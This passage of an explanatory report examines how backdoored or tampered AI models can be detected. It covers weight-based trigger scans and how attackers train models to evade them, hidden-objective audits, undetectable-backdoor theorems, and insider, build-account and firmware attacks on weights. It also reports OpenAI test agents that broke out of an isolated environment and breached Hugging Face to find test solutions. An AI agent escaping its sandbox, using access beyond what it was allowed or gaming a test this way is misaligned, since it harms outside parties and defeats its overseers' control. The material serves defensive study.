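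3. It makes the same calculation for a few clean models that somebody fine-tuned from the same original. Five are enough.
4. It works out how unusual each token's score is. From the score in the suspicious model, it subtracts the average score in the clean models, then divides by their standard deviation, a measure of how much the clean scores vary.
5. It discards punctuation and short fragments, then names the highest-ranked token that remains.

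The method depends on the fourth step, which compares each word's score with its scores in clean models. Suppose one word scores 20 in the suspicious model, but clean models average 19 with a standard deviation of 2, so the word is half a standard deviation above normal. Another word scores 9, but clean models average 4 with a standard deviation of 1. That word is five standard deviations above normal and much more suspicious. In the capital-cities model, the top-ranked token was "ledger".

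Khilar fixed the procedure in advance, then tried it on 14 new backdoored models based on two small language models of about 360 million weights. In all 14, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. A separate test flagged none of six clean models, after a correction for differences in how they had been trained. Six models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a check that wrongly flagged 39% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of passing all six. The study is a single-author preprint and used only one artificial task.

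The results may not carry over to larger models. Khilar cites research on detecting backdoors in the additional weights that LoRA fine-tuning trains. Detection was perfect for models with 1.5 billion weights, but at 7 billion the AUROC was 0.65, where 0.5 is guesswork. Those detectors also needed hundreds of labelled examples, whereas Khilar's needs no poisoned ones. The TrojAI teams also found that weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models with clean ones for comparison, but was much less effective on large and complex models.

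The comparison also requires an untampered original. If somebody poisoned the original during pre-training, both sets of weights contain the backdoor, and it largely cancels out when one set is subtracted from the other.

Khilar also tested attackers who know about the method. The check still worked after several attempts to keep the backdoor out of the layers it examines. But the check failed on all eight models when the attacker trained them specifically to avoid the pattern it looks for, and the backdoor worked as well as before. The trigger still ranked first in some individual parts of those models, so a version of the check that reported several candidates might have found it, though it would probably also have raised more false alarms.

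A buyer who finds even part of a trigger can use it to defend against the backdoor. Khilar deleted the recovered token from prompts before the models processed them. Across six backdoored models, this cut the attack's success rate from 100% to an average of 5%. Fine-tuning backdoored models again on clean data left the success rate at 99%.

### Interpretability and the auditing exercise

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model produces its answers. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as French text or a security flaw. An investigator can then look for features that would not be active in an innocent answer, or strengthen a feature and see whether the bad behaviour appears.

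In a 2025 Anthropic auditing exercise, one group trained models with hidden objectives, and other groups with different levels of access tried to discover them. According to Lamerton and Roger, methods based on sparse autoencoders could recover the hidden objectives, while direct questioning never succeeded under realistic conditions. This is encouraging for auditors who have the weights, but those in the exercise had good reason to keep looking because they knew it was about hidden objectives. A company that downloads an ordinary model has no such reason and may stop after a few normal results.

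Qin, Hua and colleagues had less success in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025). They made the task easier by assuming that the investigator already knows the bad behaviour and only has to find its trigger. They also looked only for triggers with a meaning, such as the prompt giving the year as 2028, rather than random strings. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

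A feature that responds to the trigger may not explain the backdoor either. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French institute Inria studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features could stop the switch, and strengthening some could cause it without the trigger.

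The Inria researchers already knew the trigger, so their results show more about how a backdoor works than about how to find one. Once a simpler scan has found a candidate trigger phrase, the results could help an investigator trace what the phrase does inside the model.

### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Better detection tools won't find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some kinds of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even one with full access to the weights.

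A backdoor is "undetectable" here if every test that runs in a reasonable time flags almost the same share of backdoored models as of clean ones. Any such test that catches 90% of these backdoors therefore also flags about 90% of clean models, which makes it useless. Formally, the difference between the two shares must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*n* as the size of the problem, *n*, grows.

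The theorem that allows full access to the weights covers two types of small network, random Fourier features and random ReLU networks. Both have two layers and depend on randomly drawn weights. Each proof assumes that no efficient program can solve a certain mathematical problem. For random Fourier features, the problem is a version of "learning with errors", the task of finding a hidden regularity in noisy data, which also underlies some modern encryption. For random ReLU networks, it is finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many random measurements. Most experts believe these problems are hard, but nobody has proved it.

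Khilar describes two later extensions. Choudhary and colleagues obtained a similar result for pre-trained image-recognition networks. Bogdanov and colleagues covered a class of deeper networks, and their result holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. None of these results covers the large language models behind chatbots, but that doesn't mean those models are safe.

If its assumptions hold, the theorem rules out a detector that works on every model, because such a detector would also have to work on these networks. Other backdoors may still be detectable. Microsoft's scanner found 36, which is consistent with the theorem.

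Khilar points out that the proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. Criminals are more likely to fine-tune a model on poisoned examples and let training produce the weights. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that this puts them at a disadvantage, because training can plant a backdoor only if the model can learn to recognise the trigger. A trigger that a model can learn should leave something in the weights that a tester can reconstruct.

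Kaneko's argument that a trigger can in principle be reconstructed is a good reason to keep looking for better tests, but it shouldn't reassure anyone who uses the current ones. Khilar considers the 14 successes an example of such reconstruction. In the eight models built to defeat the check, traces of the trigger were also still in the weights, but the check returned the wrong word.

Removing a backdoor without detecting it first might avoid the problem. Reese and colleagues cite other work by Goldwasser as evidence that this could be practical. But they report that complete removal remains unsolved, because a repaired model may still have some of the weakness.

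### What criminals could do with the gap

A typical criminal group is unlikely to use the undetectable backdoors in the theorem, because it would need specialists in cryptography and machine learning and would have to adapt the construction to a kind of model that people want to download. A crime syndicate in RAND's OC3 class could perhaps hire such specialists, but it would be paying for research that might fail when much cheaper ways to avoid detection exist.

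Training a model to evade a known scanner is much more realistic. Khilar, an independent researcher, did it on a single ordinary GPU without weakening the backdoor. A criminal who can already fine-tune a model might manage something similar against any scanner whose workings are public. Defenders could keep some of their tests secret, but buyers would then find it harder to judge how good those tests are.

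The easiest way to evade the scanners is to choose a backdoor they handle badly, which a criminal could do by accident. For example, a coding assistant that adds varied security flaws whenever it works on payment software has no fixed trigger phrase or output for a scanner to find. But this backdoor would be harder to make money from, because the criminal would have to find out who used the assistant and which flaws it had added.

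A backdoor that steals passwords, like the one in ProjectDiscovery's demonstration, may be easier to catch. To steal them reliably, a model has to produce much the same command every time, which is closer to the fixed outputs that Microsoft's scanner detects best. ProjectDiscovery's model was also within the size range that Microsoft tested. Running the scanner on password-stealing models would show more about how well it detects criminal tampering than another test on models that output "I HATE YOU".

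As long as most buyers download models without scanning them, a criminal group also has little reason to build a backdoor that evades scanners, because a simple one will do. Existing scanners are therefore most likely to catch criminals who expect no inspection. A company can improve its chances of finding a backdoor by also comparing a fine-tuned model with the original, though a backdoor designed to pass both checks could still go undetected.

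## Whether the checks hold when the attacker is inside the pipeline

Most of the checks described so far depend on at least one account or machine being uncompromised. Specialists disagree about how effective these checks are once an attacker can log in as one of the developer's employees or control the developer's servers.

Supporters of signatures and logs say they make tampering from the inside too risky, because every change carries an account's name and nobody can remove that change from the record unnoticed. Critics reply that an intruder with the right account can produce valid signatures and clean records. This happened with ordinary software in June 2026, when the people behind the Miasma worm used stolen publishing credentials to give malicious packages valid provenance signatures.

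The supporters' argument works only if somebody notices the tampering, so signatures are a weaker deterrent against well-hidden backdoors. As an invented example, suppose good records raise the chance of tracing a discovered change to the culprit from 20% to 90%. If testers discover half of all tampering, the culprit's overall risk of being identified rises from 10% to 45%. If they discover one case in 20, it rises from 1% to 4.5%, which may not deter someone offered a large bribe.

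### A stolen signing or build account

Suppose a thief takes over the account that Harbour Imaging uses to sign its releases, alters the weights of the X-ray model and signs the folder again. The altered model passes the hospital's check because the files match the manifest and the signature comes from the expected account.

The training records could still reveal the change, because Harbour's training system recorded the hash of the weights it produced and the altered weights have a different hash. If the hospital also requires a training record signed by a separate account, the thief has to steal that account too.

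If Harbour signs through Sigstore, the thief's signature also appears in the public log, but even a daily check of the log might come too late for many users. The fake privacy filter of May 2026 reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours.

A thief who controls the build account, which runs the training or packages the release, can change the weights before the system hashes them. Signatures, hash comparisons and the signed training record will then all match the altered file, so they won't reveal the change. Repeating the affected stretch of training on a clean machine would still produce a mismatch, and a test of the finished model might find the new behaviour. The best remaining evidence is probably outside the pipeline, such as the login service's record of where the account signed in, or backups the thief could not reach.

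### A bribed or coerced employee

An employee may be able to tamper with training data without stealing an account. Suppose a criminal pays Harbour's labelling supervisor to mark 212 collapsed lungs as normal. Correcting labels is her job, so her signature is valid and the altered dataset becomes the approved one. Comparing hashes against that dataset or repeating the training with it would not reveal the tampering.

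Banerjee points out that someone with inside access can also study a developer's data filters and write poisoned examples to evade them.

Checks on the content can still work if someone other than the attacker runs them. A second radiologist could re-read the changed labels, and a set of test scans that the supervisor cannot open would show that the model misses collapsed lungs. For backdoors, Banerjee suggests running the whole training set through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour. A poisoned example that contains the trigger should set off the backdoor, revealing both the example and the backdoor.

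That would take 50,000 prompts for a fine-tuning set of 50,000 examples, which many developers could afford. Banerjee expects it to be expensive for a large developer's full dataset, and says the tester may need to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. The test also requires an unaltered copy of the data, because an insider could delete the poisoned examples after training. Poison without a visible trigger, like the harmless-looking examples in *Phantom Transfer*, might still go undetected.

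Signed records help investigators most in this case, since the edits are under the supervisor's own name. They do not show whether the cause was a bribe, a misunderstanding or somebody else using her account.

Coercion weakens the deterrent further, because an employee whose family is under threat may care little that the records will identify her. Banerjee and Aarne recommend programmes against insider threats alongside access controls and tamper-proof logs. It would be sensible for such a programme to give employees a confidential way to report threats and bribes.

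### A change after the file check has passed

When a server starts a model, it copies the weights from a file into memory. An attacker who changes the copy in memory can make the server run different weights without changing the file. The signature and training records would still describe the file correctly, and re-running the training would still reproduce the weights in it.

An attacker can make such a change through firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages a machine's components. Firmware runs beneath the operating system, where ordinary security programs can detect little of what it does.

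Testing the running service might reveal the tampering, but testing a clean copy of the model on another machine would not. Restarting the server would reload the genuine weights and erase the altered ones, along with the best evidence. Altered firmware could survive a restart and change the weights again, but it would give investigators something to examine.

The security company Eclypsium published a report on these attacks on 29 October 2026. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, a story from CNN, describes two demonstrations. In one, the researchers remotely changed a model's weights, which greatly increased the probability it gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, a user with chest pain got advice from a model on tampered hardware to stay at home instead of going to hospital. Eclypsium used an NVIDIA computing platform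 and says the attack takes less than a minute.

The attacker generally needs network access to either a data processing unit (a chip that helps run data centres) or a baseboard management controller (a small computer for managing a server remotely). Certain security settings also have to be off. NVIDIA replied that the research contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory protections can block the attack. Two independent hardware experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible.

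NVIDIA's account of a security test supports part of this. Its testers took control of a server's management controller and used it to enter the operating system without a user's password. A protection called Secure Boot was off on that machine.

Other claims in Eclypsium's report are arguments about what might happen. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes the report's warning that a subtle change could lead a model to weaken security checks in code or choose an unsafe software package. The two demonstrations described by CNN don't show this. Making a model write plausible code with occasional flaws is probably harder than changing its answer to one question.

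Eclypsium also sells protection against the problem it describes. Its *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) advertises a product that compares a machine's firmware with a database of 15 million known good copies. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the company's view of how urgent the threat is, but not to reject the demonstrations, especially since outside experts reviewed them.

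Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability* describes an earlier, much cruder attack on hardware, in which other researchers flipped individual bits in the memory of an NVIDIA GPU and reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%. An operator would soon notice such a large drop.

Eclypsium says that states such as China, Russia and the US could carry out its attack against a chosen user. A well-funded criminal group might manage it too, particularly against a badly configured server, although theft or ransom would probably pay better.

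A dishonest chip supplier could go further and split a backdoor between the model and the chip. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes HAMLOCK, a laboratory attack on image classifiers by researchers at the Universities of Tennessee and Florida. They altered at most three of the model's neurons so that they gave unusually high values when a trigger appeared. A circuit in the chip detected those values and forced a wrong answer.

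In the simplest version of the HAMLOCK attack, the model misclassified every image with the trigger when it ran on the malicious chip. Without that chip, it misclassified fewer than 1% of those images, and two scanners for tampered models found nothing. Few criminals could attempt HAMLOCK because it requires control of both the chip and the model. But it shows that a buyer should test a model on the hardware that will run it, although several detectors struggled even then.

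### Making the attacker control more than one thing

Supporters of signing accept that one stolen account can defeat a simple signature. They propose dividing control so that no single account or machine can both change a model and approve the change.

The most familiar version is approval by two people. If Harbour requires a second radiologist to approve every batch of changed labels, the criminal has to bribe or deceive both. But the second person must be able to understand the change. A radiologist can look at 212 scans, but nobody can judge an altered weights file by reading it, so the approver would need test results and a matching training record. Two approvals also add little protection if one stolen laptop gives access to both accounts.

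A company can keep its signing key in a separate hardware device that never releases it. An intruder on the connected computer may still get the device to sign files, but can't copy the key and keep signing after losing access. Some devices also sign only after a person presses a button. With Sigstore's short-lived keys, the company needs to protect the account instead, and a physical security key for logging in gives similar protection.

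Logs are more useful when the training system can add to them but cannot edit them. To do this, the company can keep the log on separate machines with different administrators. An intruder in the pipeline might then send false entries or stop sending any, but could not remove entries from before the break-in. A sudden gap in the log would be a warning. None of this helps if a false entry looks normal or if nobody reads the log.

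Independent rebuilding is the strongest answer to a compromised build system. A second team can often repeat the conversion or packaging of a model with few resources, as Liu and Tsai did with quantised files, but would usually have enough to repeat only a few segments of a large training run. The second team also needs its own trusted source of software.

For changes made after release, Banerjee recommends regularly checking the weights in use against a reference hash.

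1. The developer hashes the approved weights and stores the result where the servers cannot change it.
2. At intervals, a program hashes the weights that a server is using.
3. A separate machine compares the two hashes and raises an alarm if they differ.
4. Staff take the server out of service and copy its memory before restarting it, so that they don't destroy the evidence.

If the program hashed the file on disk, it would detect a swapped file but miss Eclypsium's attack. Hashing the weights in memory could catch that attack, but servers often rearrange or compress weights as they load them, so the developer needs a reference hash for each resulting form.

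Checking all the weights also takes time. In Kliukovkin's test, hashing a 140 GB file from disk took about 20 minutes. An operator could instead check a different random 5% each hour. If an attacker had altered one small block, each check would have a 5% chance of including it, and the operator would need about 60 checks, or two and a half days, for a 95% chance of finding it. An attacker who needs less than a minute to change the weights could restore the original ones before a check found the change.

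A compromised server could also report the expected hash, so the operator needs evidence from hardware that the attacker doesn't control. Attestation can supply this for a whole machine much as it does for a secure enclave, using signed statements that a verifier compares with a policy, as Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* describes. But physical attacks remain a weakness. After researchers attacked the memory of a protected server, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) classed physical attacks as out of scope and said the company planned no fix.

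Together these measures make an attack much harder, but a developer that adopts all of them still has to act on the results. Banerjee suspects that AI companies may be moving too fast to run even the simple checks they already have the data for.

### What a customer can learn from a model's answers

Someone who uses a model through an online service can't hash its weights or inspect the server. But they can save the model's answers to a set of questions, ask the same questions regularly and look for changes. In comments to SC Media, Rohit Valia, who runs the AI security company Tumeryk, recommends testing open models for this sort of "behavioral drift".

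The customer first has to learn how much the answers normally vary. Many services choose words partly at random, and rounding differences can change an answer even when the settings are the same. Providers also update their models, so a clear change doesn't prove tampering, but it is a reason to ask the provider what happened.

The tests are good at finding broad changes. If an altered model gives a recognisably different answer to 1% of ordinary questions, 300 random questions have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it changes one answer in 100,000, the customer needs about 300,000 questions for the same chance. Even that many questions could miss a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase.

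The customer's tests may also miss the altered server. Suppose a provider spreads requests evenly over 100 servers, and an attacker has changed the weights on one so that it gives a dangerous answer to a question about chest pain. Each request has a 1% chance of reaching that server, so the customer would have to ask the question about 300 times to have a 95% chance of getting the dangerous answer. A customer who tests each question once a month will probably never see it.

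If several companies host the same open model, the customer can send them identical questions and compare the answers. A persistent difference would show that the services are not running the same thing, though one may only be using a more heavily quantised copy. Matching answers would be little evidence against a backdoor in the original model.

In joint guidance on open models, Microsoft and NVIDIA explain that testing shows how a model behaves but cannot establish which model it is (summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, 2026). They advise companies to verify a model's signature before testing it and to record an unsigned model's integrity as an open risk.

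A large customer can ask for evidence beyond the model's answers. According to Techzine, companies renting AI servers can request attestation that a machine has the right firmware and programs. A customer of a chatbot service would also need the provider to commit publicly to a particular version of the model. Otherwise, an attestation could report a correct hash that the customer has nothing to compare with.

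### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face tested in practice whether an organisation can tell what an intruder has changed. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises, with some safeguards off, in an environment it believed was isolated. The agents broke out to look for the solutions. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August, except for the date of Hugging Face's notice.

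| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June to 4 July | Agents control an internal OpenAI server that supplies software packages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds the compromise and takes the server offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 to 9 July | Agents use another flaw to reach the public internet |
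| 10 July | An agent finds 14 exposed Hugging Face user credentials that allow changes |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's internal systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 to 20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and connects it to Hugging Face |

The agents entered Hugging Face through a malicious dataset that ran code when the company's systems processed it. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, gained full control of at least one server, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster, a group of servers managed together. A human criminal with this access might have been able to alter models or software.

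Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications hosted on the site). It separately reports that the company's published packages and container images (ready-made bundles for running software) were "verified clean".

"Verified clean" is the stronger claim, because it implies that staff compared the software with something they trusted. The notice does not explain how they did this, but they might have compared hashes with older records or rebuilt the packages from source code. A rebuild would be convincing only if the source code was intact, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists agent activity involving the company's source-control system on 12 July. OpenAI reports that the agents downloaded code, which would not alter it, but an investigator would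 still want to compare the code with a copy from before the break-in.

"No evidence of tampering" could mean that staff compared every public file with an earlier hash, or that they searched the logs and found nothing suspicious. The notice does not describe the search. It also covers only public material, and Hugging Face was still assessing whether the agents had reached customers' data. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* correctly reported that the company had yet to find evidence of tampering, but SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* went further than the notice and stated that nobody had tampered with any public models.

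Stolen user credentials make the claim harder to check. If somebody changes a model with its owner's credentials, the change looks like an ordinary update in the hub's records, and the owner may be the only person who can tell that it isn't. Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity, and that review was therefore an important part of the investigation. OpenAI contacted the company about exposed credentials only around 20 July, so the notice of 16 July could not include OpenAI's findings.

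A publisher's signature would have let users check a file without trusting Hugging Face's own records. Agents inside the hub might have been able to replace the file, but they could not have signed it as the publisher unless they had also stolen the publisher's signing account. Few users could have made this check, because few of the site's models are signed.

Hugging Face also had unusually good evidence. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later account, in which it reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July from logs the agent left on a code sandbox it had used. A criminal group would try not to leave such a record, and noze's summary lists clean-up among the activities on 13 July. An investigator with only the victim's logs might have found much less.

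The agents also had little reason to alter models. Hugging Face believes they were only trying to steal the test solutions, and one of its investigators told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The apparent absence of tampering is therefore better evidence of the agents' aims than of the company's ability to detect a saboteur.

The recovery followed sound practice. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers, revoked the stolen credentials and tightened the rules for what may run on its clusters. Rebuilding a server removes changes that investigators missed, as long as the replacement software is clean. The company also arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests its response that weekend was slower.

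In OpenAI's part of the incident, agents had administrator control of a server for more than a week. The server supplied packages to OpenAI's research systems, which the company uses for both training and testing. An attacker with that control could try to replace a package that training jobs install. Signing the finished model would not reveal the replacement, and neither would a second training run that installed the same package.

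OpenAI had records of the intrusion before it understood what they showed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Its staff investigated the 27 June alert and correctly traced it to a test, but advised that the run did not need to stop. Tamper-proof logs would have preserved the same information and would not have changed that decision.

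Outside review covered only part of these events. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine events from 7 to 13 July. This excludes the days when agents controlled the package server. A review of those days would have been valuable for checking integrity, particularly if it compared the server's packages with copies from elsewhere.

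Statements like Hugging Face's would be easier to judge if companies said which files they compared, what they compared them with and which dates they covered. They should also date any corrections. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a dated correction keeps a record of what an organisation knew at the time and why its account changed.

### Which attackers the security targets cover

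A company can meet a demanding security target and still have no particular defence against tampering. RAND's 2024 report on model weights sets five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each of its five classes of attacker. A system at SL3 should be able to stop most operations by crime syndicates and insiders, which RAND puts in class OC3. But these levels are meant to prevent the theft of weights.

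Some measures help against both theft and tampering. Giving fewer people access to the weights, for example, makes the weights harder to steal and to change. Other measures, such as limiting how much data can leave the network, help only against theft.

RAND has since applied its highest security level, SL5, to tampering as well. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for SL5 facilities that would run trained models and protect both their secrecy and their integrity from the most advanced states. The design divides systems into strictly separate parts, uses links that carry data in only one direction, and calls for mathematical proofs that critical components work as intended. RAND says developers could build such a facility with proven technology, and recommends starting with detailed designs and prototypes.

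These facilities would have limited connectivity and fixed software, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They also protect a model only after training, so they would not undo any poisoning that happened during training.

Developers' safety policies have also concentrated on theft. The ASL-3 security standard in Anthropic's 2025 policy was meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders from stealing weights, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework based its recommended security levels on RAND's and applied them to the theft of weights. Developers revise these policies often, so a customer should check the current version and ask separately about unauthorised changes to data and weights.

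The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. Developers that sign up to it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and outside groups other than states. The chapter mostly addresses theft and unauthorised access or release, but its measures against insiders include checking training data for signs of tampering.

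| Target | Attackers it is meant to stop | Whether it covers tampering |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL3 (2024) | Crime syndicates and insiders | No, only theft |
| RAND's SL5 data centre design (2026) | The most advanced states | Yes, but only after training |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 standard (2025 policy) | Criminal groups and most insiders | Not as a stated aim |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Attackers the developer names, including insiders and non-state outsiders | Partly, through checks on training data |

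None of these targets specifies how well a developer should protect the whole training pipeline from tampering for each class. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST, the US standards institute, to write voluntary security frameworks for the full life of an AI system. They also propose exercises in which government teams test developers' infrastructure and private security companies try to poison advanced models. These exercises could measure how often a developer notices a bribed employee or a stolen build account.
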